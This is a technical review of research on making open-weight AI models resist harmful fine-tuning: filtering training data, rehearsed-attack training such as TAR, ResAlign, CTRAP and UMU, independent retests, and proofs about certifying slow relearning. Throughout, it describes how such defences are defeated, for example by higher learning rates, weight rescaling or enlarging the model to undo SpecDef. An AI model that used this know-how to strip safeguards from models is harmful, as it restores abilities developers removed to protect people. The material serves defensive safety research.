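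Suppression makes classification mistakes more harmful, because the model trains against any harmless page that ends up in the suppression set. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used only the pages with the highest scores. About 94% of these were medical, but the selection included only half of all medical pages. A filter can also miss knowledge in an unfamiliar form. WMDP's labelled examples are scientific papers, but the same facts may appear in lectures, news articles or exams. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in those forms to broaden the classifier's training data.

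In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But filtering can't remove anything from a model that has already been trained. A developer who later decides that another subject is dangerous has to train a new model or fall back on unlearning. Training a single 6.9-billion-weight model in that study took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the leading models have more than a hundred times as many weights.

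### Abilities made of harmless parts

Some unwanted abilities overlap so much with useful ones that removing the obvious training data does little to weaken them. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model. The company had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, and still did better than its predecessor. A model that understands how programs work can evidently find many of their flaws.

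A reader of O'Brien's posts objected to filtering on the grounds that a model trained without any text on explosives may still know enough physics and chemistry to work out the principles. Shumailov and colleagues make the same objection to unlearning.

Harmful tendencies are even harder to prevent by filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from an earlier project, one of which had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then used an automatic grader to score how far each model complied with new harmful requests. The filtered model scored 0.56 and the unfiltered one 0.55. When the attackers put examples in the prompt instead, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 against 0.67. The researchers suspect that filtering works only for behaviour that requires precise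 knowledge, which complying with a request or writing an insult does not.

Explicit pictures, the case Li and colleagues had in mind, probably fall somewhere in between. Both *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* used only language models, so they don't show how many examples an image model that had never seen such a picture would need before it could produce one.

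## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

Filtering and suppression must happen during pretraining. A developer with a finished model needs another way to make one subject hard to learn, and several research groups have tried to train such resistance into the weights. If they can do this without making the model bad at learning everything else, that would disprove premise 4, the claim that nobody can withhold few-shot learning for the unsafe task alone.

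### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary unlearning changes how a model behaves now. To prepare it for later training as well, a developer can rehearse the attack: fine-tune a copy of the model for a few steps, measure how much of the unwanted ability comes back, and adjust the original weights so that the same training would bring back less. In its simplest form, the objective is to

minimise F(A(θ)) + λ · R(θ)

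where A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and F and R are the forget and retain terms from ordinary unlearning. The developer repeats this hundreds of times with different simulated attacks. The technique comes from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. Here they want starting weights that make one task slow. Henderson and colleagues had already tried this on a small language model in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023).

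To train SOPHON, the defence that kept an image classifier from learning CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks of up to 50 updates. They drew the learning rate at random from five values between 0.000001 and 0.01, and sometimes replaced the network's last layer with random weights before the attack. They counted the error after every update, not only at the end, so that the network would resist throughout the attack.

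They minimised −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. Simply reversing the classifier's usual loss tends to make training diverge, because the gradient grows as the predictions get worse. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the size of the gradient on that class's score shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 with their loss, but grows from 0.5 to 0.99 with the reversed loss. NPO fixes the same problem in gradient ascent in much the same way.

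Deng and colleagues also protected a small diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures of 100 kinds of things), against learning to generate faces. After 20 passes through a set of face pictures, its loss was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a fresh network. The protected model's loss on the original pictures had risen only from 0.478 to 0.500. The few-shot argument is about this kind of model, though this one is far smaller than Stable Diffusion.

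For language models, the best-known early version is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first unlearned hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained it for 750 rounds against simulated 64-step attacks. When they rewarded the model for a high loss on the attacker's data, it learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then recovered. They had more success rewarding high entropy, where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and this eventually held the attack back at every step.

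They tested the result with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP accuracy, and the post-attack figures are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | RMU, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

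TAR lowered the model's accuracy on other academic subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Averaging across attacks also obscures the most successful ones. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style training and against some learning rates not used in the rehearsals.

### ResAlign's objective

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to Stable Diffusion. They suspect that earlier unlearning methods are fragile because they make the model safe at one setting of the weights and ignore the settings nearby, which even harmless fine-tuning may reach. ResAlign therefore minimises three terms:

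F(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [F(θ′) − F(θ)]

F is the negative of the usual denoising loss on sexually explicit pictures, so it is low when the model is bad at producing them. R measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. In the third term, θ′ is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run, so the bracketed expression measures how much harmful ability the run restores. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

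The terms in F combine to give (1 − β) · F(θ) + β · F(θ′), a weighted average of the model's harmfulness before and after fine-tuning. With β at 0.9, the detector flagged 1.7% of pictures after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset and 6.1% after another. With β at 1, the objective no longer includes the model's harmfulness before fine-tuning, and the rates rose to 16% and 24%. Li and colleagues suggest that training also became unstable at that setting.

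### Estimating the effect of fine-tuning

To reduce F(θ′), the developer needs to know how a small change in the released weights θ would change F after the attack. One gradient step turns θ into θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss used in fine-tuning. A small change in θ therefore comes out of that step multiplied by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. After T steps, the change has passed through T such factors:

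∂θ′/∂θ = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) ··· (I − ηH_{T−1})

For a single weight with H = 2 and η = 0.1, each factor is 0.8, and after 20 steps about 1% of the original change is left. For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Software can multiply a vector by H without storing all of H, but it has to keep every intermediate version of the model in memory. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, Li and colleagues could fit only three steps on a high-end A100 graphics card, far fewer than a realistic fine-tuning run takes.

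The usual shortcut, which SOPHON and TAR both take, is to ignore all these factors and treat a change in θ as if it reached θ′ intact. ResAlign uses a better approximation. Fine-tuning usually ends close to where it started, so Li and colleagues treat θ′ as the solution to a different problem:

minimise L(θ′) + (1/2γ) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The second term is a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and γ sets how weak it is. (The lowest value of this sum, as a function of θ, is known as the Moreau envelope of L.) At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

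∇L(θ′) + (θ′ − θ)/γ = 0

This equation ties θ′ directly to θ, without any reference to the steps in between. Differentiating it with respect to θ gives a system of linear equations for the gradient x that the developer wants:

(H + I/γ) · x = g/γ

Here g is the gradient of F at the fine-tuned weights, and H is the Hessian of L at the same point. ResAlign sets γ to 1 and solves the system by starting from x = 0 and replacing x with g − Hx five times. For a single weight with H = 0.5 and g = 3, the exact answer is 3/1.5 = 2, and the five rounds give 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and about 2.06. The usual shortcut gives the same answer as the first round, 3. The rounds converge only if the curvature is small enough, and Li and colleagues found that larger values of γ made the estimate less stable.

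After one harmless fine-tuning run, 7% of pictures were flagged with this method, compared with 16% with the usual shortcut. The method added about eight minutes to a training run of roughly an hour. Its estimate is still approximate, because real fine-tuning doesn't include the method's penalty and stops after a set number of steps.

### Varying the rehearsals

A model trained against only one simulated attack may resist only that attack. ResAlign therefore picks new data and settings for each simulated run. It draws the learning rate from three values and the number of steps from 5, 10, 20 and 30, and it varies the loss, the optimiser and whether the run uses full fine-tuning or LoRA. It averages the gradients from these runs before updating the model.

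Varying the simulated fine-tuning improved resilience more than the better gradient did. After harmless fine-tuning, the detector flagged 22.7% of pictures from a version without any of ResAlign's additions and 18.3% from one with only the improved gradient. Varying the data lowered the rate to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well lowered it to 1.9%. The simulated data included some explicit pictures, so the simulations covered more than accidental relearning.

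### Flat regions of the loss

Li and colleagues suggest that ResAlign works by moving the model to a region where F is flat. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small distance σ in a random direction. The slope of F then makes no difference on average, because uphill and downhill shifts cancel out, and the expected rise in F is approximately

(σ² / 2d) · (sum of the curvatures of F)

where d is the number of weights and the sum, called the trace of the Hessian, has one second derivative for each weight. With two weights, curvatures of 4 and 2, and a shift of 0.1, the expected rise is 0.0025 × 6 = 0.015. If both curvatures were ten times smaller, so would the rise be.

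This is a plausible account of harmless fine-tuning, although, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a small sum of curvatures can also result from large positive and negative values that cancel out. It fits an attack much less well. Somebody who trains on explicit pictures moves straight up the slope of F rather than in a random direction, so the slope no longer averages out. Flatness can even help such an attacker, since Rosati and colleagues point out that a model in a flat region tolerates larger learning rates. They expect simple flattening to fail for that reason, but leave open the possibility that a more targeted reduction in curvature could give some resistance.

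### Harmless and harmful data

ResAlign's results show the same split. The harmless pictures that reversed AdvUnlearn's unlearning came from DreamBench++, from which Li and colleagues took pictures of people and artistic styles, and DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures that users had generated. IMMA and Meta-Unlearning are other defences that simulate fine-tuning. The original model's rate was 36.0%.

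| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Unlearning | not given | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| IMMA | not given | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

DreamBench++ is the cleaner test because ResAlign's simulated fine-tuning had used other pictures based on DiffusionDB. The rates also stayed low at learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.001, with LoRA, and after popular personalisation methods. For example, when Li and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach the model a particular dog, the rate was 0.2%. The new pictures of the dog scored 0.861 on a standard measure of resemblance, compared with 0.876 for the original model.

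The protected model can produce distorted or mosaic-like pictures when prompts are close to the forbidden subject, even if they are innocent. Li and colleagues could avoid this by replacing F with the gentler loss from ESD, but the model then started at 6.1% and rose to 8.2% and 11.8% after harmless fine-tuning.

They also tried attacks designed with ResAlign in mind. One rewarded the fine-tuning for moving the weights far from the released ones, in case the protection held only near them. This made little difference on harmless data, with rates of about 3% and 5%. On a dataset of only explicit pictures, the rate rose to 24%, two-thirds of the original model's. Another attack moved from harmless pictures to explicit ones in four stages, and the rate rose substantially only in the last stage, which introduced the most explicit pictures.

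This contrast led Li and colleagues to argue that perfect resilience may be impossible. Harmless data restore the ability only as a side effect of learning something else, and a developer can hope to prevent that side effect while still allowing the other learning. Explicit images train the model directly on what it is meant not to produce. To block this training, the developer would have to remove every gradient that leads towards explicit images, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic in a model this large.

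The contrast is consistent with their argument but does not prove it. ResAlign rehearsed at most 30 steps at a time, and its estimate assumes that fine-tuning stays close to the released weights. A method with longer rehearsals might resist explicit data for longer. The comparison also lacked a never-trained model, so some of the 24% may come from an ability that ResAlign had only suppressed.

### Letting the model break

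In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly blame relearning in language models on the models' general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves largely intact. They applied NPO and RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text, to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. Both defences slowed the attack at first, but after 400 steps the models were about as harmful as an undefended one.

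They therefore stopped trying to make the harmful task hard to learn. CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", prepares the model so that learning the task destroys its other abilities. The objective is

alignment loss(θ) + λ · C(θ − α · ∇L_harm(θ))

The alignment loss trains the model to answer ordinary questions well and refuse harmful ones. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one simulated step of harmful training. C is low when the model predicts one fixed token, such as "error", throughout ordinary conversation, regardless of the preceding text. Minimising the sum produces a model that works normally but moves towards repeating that token when someone trains it on harmful data.

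Yi and colleagues report that this countered harmful fine-tuning on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, while harmless fine-tuning still worked. Their attacks used at most 500 harmful examples and a single learning rate, because they were considering attacks through a provider's fine-tuning service. Someone with the weights could try other learning rates, or mix in ordinary text to keep the model's language intact. Their own tests suggest that mixing in text has some promise, since the model then learned the harmful task and collapsed more gradually.

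Meta-Unlearning is a similar defence for image models. It makes the gradients for harmful and harmless pictures conflict, so that training the model on harmful pictures makes it worse at generating harmless ones. This kind of defence would get around premise 4 without refuting it. The model can still learn the unsafe task from a few examples, but an attacker gains nothing if the model can then do little else.

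### Keeping the ability to learn

A defence may do well on relearning tests simply because the model has become bad at learning anything. TAR's penalty R doesn't guard against this, because it measures what the model can do before an attack, not what it can still learn. The penalty could instead compare the model after the simulated attack with the original model before the attack, but this would penalise every change the training makes, including useful ones.

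Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, propose a fairer comparison, which they call Update-Matched Unlearning, or UMU. (They are a different group from the ResAlign researchers.) They fine-tune a copy of the defended model on the forgotten answers and record the change in its weights, Δ. They then add Δ both to the defended model, θ, and to an undefended reference, θ₀, which has been through ordinary unlearning only. The objective is

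F(θ + Δ) + λ · KL(θ₀ + Δ, θ + Δ)

The first term keeps the forgotten answers hidden after the attack. The second measures how much the two models' predictions differ on the retain set. Suppose Δ raises the probability of some harmless word from 0.2 to 0.5 in both models. A comparison with the old reference would count this as damage and push the probability back towards 0.2, while UMU compares the two models with each other and so doesn't penalize the change. Finally, the developer briefly fine-tunes several candidate models on a new task and considers how well each one learns it when choosing which to release.

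The researchers tried this with four unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors and on FaithUn, a set of facts about real people that models learn in pretraining. To measure relearning, they trained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest, keeping the attacker's best result over several learning rates. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain set. Relearning is measured as the overlap between the model's replies and the forgotten answers. The new task is to sort news articles by topic.

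| Defence | Relearning | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Old reference, λ = 1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| UMU, λ = 1 | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| Old reference, λ = 3 | 9.7 | 74.4% |
| UMU, λ = 3 | 11.3 | 84.6% |

With the old reference, the model resisted relearning but became less able to learn new tasks. With UMU, it resisted almost as well and learned the new task, news sorting, better than the undefended model did. News sorting had also been used to select the model, but three tasks not used for selection improved too, by about a point each. Across both datasets and two model families, UMU reduced relearning by an average of 29 points for three of the unlearning methods and by under four points for NPO, which had left little to recover. UMU worked least well with RMU, where relearning on TOFU fell from 88 but still reached 52.

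This test provides the most direct evidence against premise 4, because it measured resistance and the learning of new tasks in the same model. But its measure of resistance, like Deeb and Roger's, covered only the revival of suppressed facts, so it doesn't show how fast the model would learn something it really lacked. Li, Tao and colleagues also leave attacks tailored to UMU for future work.

### Retests by other researchers

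Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against such tampering in the past few years, and a survey from May 2026 covers 15 of them. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

Rosati and colleagues cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that existing defences fail under systematic testing. Their own comparison from February 2026 supports this, as RMU resisted fine-tuning at a low learning rate but not at a higher one. The table shows how many steps other versions of Llama-3.1-8B needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology at the slowest and best of five learning rates. NPO-SAM is a variant of NPO that optimises for flat regions of the loss.

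| Defence | Accuracy at start | Steps at the slowest rate | Fewest steps at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not within 510 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | not within 510 | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | not within 510 | 43 |
| TAR | 29% | not within 510 | 66 |

Four defences looked strong when tested only at the slowest learning rate. TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps at that rate, but it passed 60% in about 66 steps at a rate ten times higher. All nine of the earlier unlearning methods in the comparison failed within 20 to 66 steps at the learning rate where each was weakest. Seeking flat regions delayed NPO's failure by only about three steps, less than the variation between runs, which is a reason to doubt that flatness alone can stop an attacker.

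TAR held out longest, so rehearsing attacks seems to have had some effect, but 66 steps is little protection for a method whose developers had mostly tested it with 500. The same paper retested IMMA on Stable Diffusion, using prompts for which the original model had produced nudity in all 205 pictures. ESD alone reduced the number of pictures with nudity to 32, and LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 119. With IMMA added, the number after the same fine-tuning was 62. These tests did not include ResAlign or UMU.

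In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues examined the related question of whether a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests still refuses after tampering. They used nine attacks on 21 open language models, five of which had added defences. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This limit matters most for defences that let the model break, because it excludes attacks that leave the model useless.

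Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is full and convincing compliance with harmful requests. TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended one. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), which is meant to make a model deteriorate under malicious training, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two models, evidently because the search had found settings that made the model harmful without ruining it.

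These failures do not prove premise 4, since a better defence may appear, but they show how little attackers have had to do to overcome existing defences. The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. When tuned to resist this weaker attack, Booster, a method that rehearses a single step of harmful training, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and to 0.41 on another. Against the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 however they tuned the defence. A provider could limit customers' fine-tuning to something like the weaker attack, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

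## Whether slow relearning can be guaranteed

A developer can try many attacks and still miss a faster one, as happened with TAR. Several researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee, which could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried.

### A measured delay and a guarantee

A measured relearning time is only an upper limit, whereas a guarantee has to be a lower one. Rosati and colleagues call such a limit a certificate. It is a number B, calculated from some property of the released weights, such that

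B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in S

where τ is the relearning time and S is the family of attacks, as before. If S contains only one attack, the certificate is "attack-relative". For a larger family, it has to hold for the fastest attack, since the attacker can choose.

Suppose a developer tries three attacks, which restore the removed ability after 40, 300 and 900 updates. The first result refutes a certificate that relearning takes at least 50 updates. But the three results can't establish a certificate of at least 30, because an attack with an untested learning rate might succeed in 10. A certificate of at least one update is always true but useless, since any model that lacks the ability needs at least one update to regain it.

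The family of attacks that a guarantee covers also has to include attacks that work. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports relearning attacks on models that had unlearned part of TOFU. Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any of them, and the Adafactor optimiser made them all useless. AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, recovered almost nothing at a learning rate of 0.000005 but restored answers at somewhat higher rates. A guarantee that covered only the plain gradient descent in this test would therefore hold even for the least resistant of these models.

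*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that developers of a defence attack it themselves, using everything they know about it. For example, if a proof assumes that the attacker follows the gradient, the developers might try Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

### The same function at different speeds

Two models can compute the same function and still learn at very different speeds. Take again the predictor f(x) = abx, where x is −1 or +1 and the correct output is x. Releases with (a, b) = (0.5, 1) and (0.125, 4) both output 0.5x, so both have a loss of ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The gradient is −0.5b for the weight a and −0.5a for the weight b. One step at a learning rate of 0.05 gives:

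| Release | New a | New b | New product | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.525 | 1.013 | 0.532 | 0.110 |
| (0.125, 4) | 0.225 | 4.003 | 0.901 | 0.005 |

A larger b increases both the gradient for a and the effect of each change in a on the product. Dividing a by 4 and multiplying b by 4 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for a by 16 and dividing the learning rate for b by 16. This speeds up relearning only up to a point. At a learning rate of 0.2, the release at (0.125, 4) overshoots to a product of 2.1, and its loss rises to 0.61.

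Rescaling a language model's queries and keys relies on the same effect. Rosati and colleagues made six rescaled versions of Pythia-14M, a tiny language model, and trained each to memorise the same 128 random pairings in the same order. All six gave identical outputs at the start, but they took between 865 and 1,825 updates to reach a set loss.

Anyone who downloads a model can rescale its weights in a single pass, without any data. If a certificate of slow relearning depends only on properties that rescaling doesn't change, such as the model's outputs, it must also hold for the rescaled version that relearns fastest. Such a certificate can be useful only if every rescaled version relearns slowly.

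### Removing all the information

Many researchers attribute fast relearning to information that unlearning leaves behind, so one might hope that a model with none of that information left would have to relearn slowly.

Mutual information makes "no information" precise by measuring, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 carries one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between the label and a model's output is 1 bit if the output always matches the label, about 0.53 bits if it is wrong a tenth of the time, and 0 bits if it never changes.

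Rosati and colleagues show with a one-weight model that zero is not enough. The predictor is

f(x) = ax

which is abx with b fixed at 1, and the label is again x. The developer releases the model with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so it reveals nothing about the label, but one gradient step of size 1 brings a to 1 and makes the model perfect.

A certificate based only on mutual information must guarantee the same minimum number of updates for every model with zero mutual information. This model relearns in one update, so that minimum can't be more than one. The guarantee is therefore useless for all such models, including any that relearn slowly.

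The same example covers filtering, where the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the trained weights and the particular documents the developer left out. Suppose a second weight learns a useful task from harmless data, while the first weight, a, stays at 0 because nothing in training changes it. The weights then don't depend on the missing documents, so the mutual information is zero, and the useful ability is intact. Relearning still takes one step, because the input x already contains the answer and the model only has to connect it to the output.

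Information can also survive in full while relearning gets slower. For example, suppose a model outputs a single number θ, which starts at 0. It trains at a learning rate of 0.5, once on a harmful example labeled +1 or −1 and ten times on harmless examples labeled 0. If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the harmless steps halve θ ten times, to about 0.0005 in size. The harmful label can be read from the sign of θ in both cases, so the full bit of information remains. But an attacker who fine-tunes at a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss falls to 0.01 needs 12 updates if the harmful example came last and 19 if it came first.

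In experiments with Pythia-160M, Rosati and colleagues moved a fixed block of training on the target task to different points in a longer stream of other text. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. They didn't measure the information in these models, so the exact result about equal information applies only to the one-number example.

Their experiment with BERT-Tiny also shows that the information left in a model may be a poor guide to how fast it relearns. To estimate the information that remained after unlearning, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. In the last layer, the classifier could extract about 0.66 bits about the forgotten topics before unlearning and 0.17 bits afterwards, no more than the 0.20 bits it could extract from a network with random weights. Yet the unlearned model relearned roughly four times as fast as the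 random network, or faster.

These estimates apply to one kind of classifier, and another kind might find information that it misses. The earlier layers also revealed slightly more information than the random network's earlier layers did.

### Rescaling the filtered models

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes training data curation as a state-of-the-art way to make models resist tampering. *Deep Ignorance* supports this view, so it matters whether its results also depend on the scale of the weights.

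Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from that study on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, and kept 100 others for testing. Each run made one pass through the training questions, which took 293 updates of plain gradient descent at a single learning rate. They repeated each run three times with the questions in a different order. Before some runs, they multiplied the queries by a factor and divided the keys by the same factor.

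| Model | Factor | Updates to reach 60% in training | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one in training accuracy. It also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* comes simply from "the parameterization chosen to represent the model", and that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance.

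The results don't support such a strong conclusion. An attacker would pick the version of each model that relearns fastest, but Rosati and colleagues never tried to speed up the unfiltered model, which might then have relearned faster than the filtered one again. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower on the test questions, though this gap is uncertain because there were three runs and only 100 questions. Training accuracy partly reflects memory of answers the model has just seen. The questions also included the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because models could guess the answers from the options, so some of the improvement may come from better guessing.

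The attack was also very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models stayed behind through 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat that longer attack on rescaled models. They limit their finding to "these runs and budget" and say that filtering can still be useful. Their experiment does show that a modest gap in relearning speed between two models is poor evidence of what knowledge the models contain, unless researchers have rescaled both.

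### Slowing the optimiser

A developer could instead try to control the speed of training directly, through the curvature of the loss. Take a loss with two weights,

L = ½(1,000,000u² + v²)

A gradient step at learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − 1,000,000η and v by 1 − η. If η is more than 0.000002, u flips sign and grows with each step, and the loss explodes. Even at that limit, v needs about 350,000 steps to halve. Without the steep direction, a learning rate of 1 would solve the problem in one step. A single direction of high curvature can therefore slow learning in all the others.

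SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, creates such directions on purpose. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In their main experiments, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues chose five layers at random, multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each by a factor α, and added a layer that cancels the extra stretching. The model's outputs stay the same, but the curvature rises with α. They prove that the highest curvature has a lower limit, which grows with the singular values, provided the layers line up suitably. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, takes less than 15 seconds.

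The researchers applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology through a method called ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's WMDP accuracy above 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, the model collapsed after 10 to 13 steps at all five learning rates tested, with an accuracy of about 20%. They defined collapse as a doubling of the model's perplexity, which means it gave the correct next token about half its former probability on average.

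GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA collapsed just as fast at that setting. After fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion produced no nudity in 205 pictures with SpecDef, compared with 62 pictures containing nudity with IMMA. The researchers also tried three optimisers that account for curvature. Muon performed best, but even it failed in every run at α = 100,000.

In these experiments, training mostly breaks the model rather than making it learn slowly and steadily. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count this as a success for the defence. A factor that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training until the model becomes unstable. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the undefended Llama took 293 steps to pass the threshold. With a factor of α = 1,000, runs ended after 33 steps on average with a harmfulness score of 0.67, although at least one of the three runs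 collapsed.

SpecDef also blocks harmless training. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presents an early version that was explicitly a global lock against training on any task. Because SpecDef gives up trainability, it is not evidence against premise 4.

### The price of undoing it

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it by using a larger model. If the defence has raised the largest singular value to M, a model about k times the size can bring it down to

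M^(1/k)

If M is 1,000,000, a model twice as large brings the value down to 1,000, one three times as large to 100, and one six times as large to 10. The defender can square M with almost no extra effort, but the attacker then needs a model only twice as large as before to reach the same value.

The researchers applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, and measured the extra size, memory and training time needed to undo it. With the factor α at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million, the attacker needed a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large as the protected one. At the highest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time for one training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. When SpecDef altered only one layer of Llama, the attacker needed much less extra size to undo it, even with a factor of a billion.

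The theorem covers methods that keep a model's outputs the same and slow its training by raising curvature. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that components other than the weight matrices, such as activation functions, can't produce unlimited curvature. A defender who wants unlimited curvature must then put it into the weight matrices, where the attacker can reduce it.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude more broadly that no method that works by slowing convergence can provide security. The developer could also try to trap the model in a bad local minimum, where every small change increases the loss, or move the weights far from any solution to the harmful task. The researchers dismiss both approaches on the basis of earlier work. Such traps are rare and hard to find, random noise can free a model from them, and attempts to gain distance through gradient ascent have failed. These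 are good reasons to doubt both approaches, but they are not part of the proof.

Undoing SpecDef only restores the speed at which the model would have relearned without it. This helped the attacker greatly with the ELM model, which relearned within 120 steps without SpecDef. If a model really lacked the knowledge, an attacker who undid SpecDef would still have to teach it. The cost law therefore doesn't show that filtering or distillation into a new model must fail, to the extent that these methods leave more to learn.

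### Slowing one task and not others

To contradict premise 4, a developer would have to raise the difficulty of the unsafe task alone. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, work out when this is possible in a simple case. The condition number κ is the highest curvature divided by the lowest, so it was 1,000,000 in the loss above. For gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size, the squared distance to the solution after t steps is at most

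(1 − 1/κ)^t

times the distance at the start. The larger κ is, the slower this limit falls.

Their attacker trains only a linear classifier on top of a fixed feature extractor θ, which is also linear, and minimises the squared error. The curvature is then θᵀKθ, where the matrix K describes how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Suppose harmful inputs vary by 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and harmless inputs by 1 and 100. Both tasks start with κ = 100. An extractor that shrinks the second direction to a tenth multiplies the curvature there by 0.01:

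| Task | Curvatures before | κ before | Curvatures after | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 and 1 | 100 | 100 and 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 1 and 100 | 100 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The harmful task is now a hundred times worse conditioned, and the harmless one is as easy as possible. If the two datasets varied in exactly the same way, every extractor would give both tasks the same κ, and the developer could not separate them. Zheng and colleagues show that success depends on the angles between the directions in which the two datasets vary. Explicit pictures and ordinary pictures of people presumably share many of these directions, which would make them hard to separate.

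The researchers train the extractor with one term that raises κ for the harmful task and another that lowers it for the harmless one. They prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough step on either term alone changes κ in the intended direction. They also report success with two kinds of deep image network, which the theory doesn't cover.

A higher κ still doesn't guarantee that every attack will be slow. The formula sets an upper limit on the remaining error, which gives a minimum speed for the attack. Raising κ lowers that minimum, but an attack can still be faster. Newton's method would solve either task in the table in one step, because it divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. An attacker could also retrain the extractor, or ignore it and work from the original inputs.

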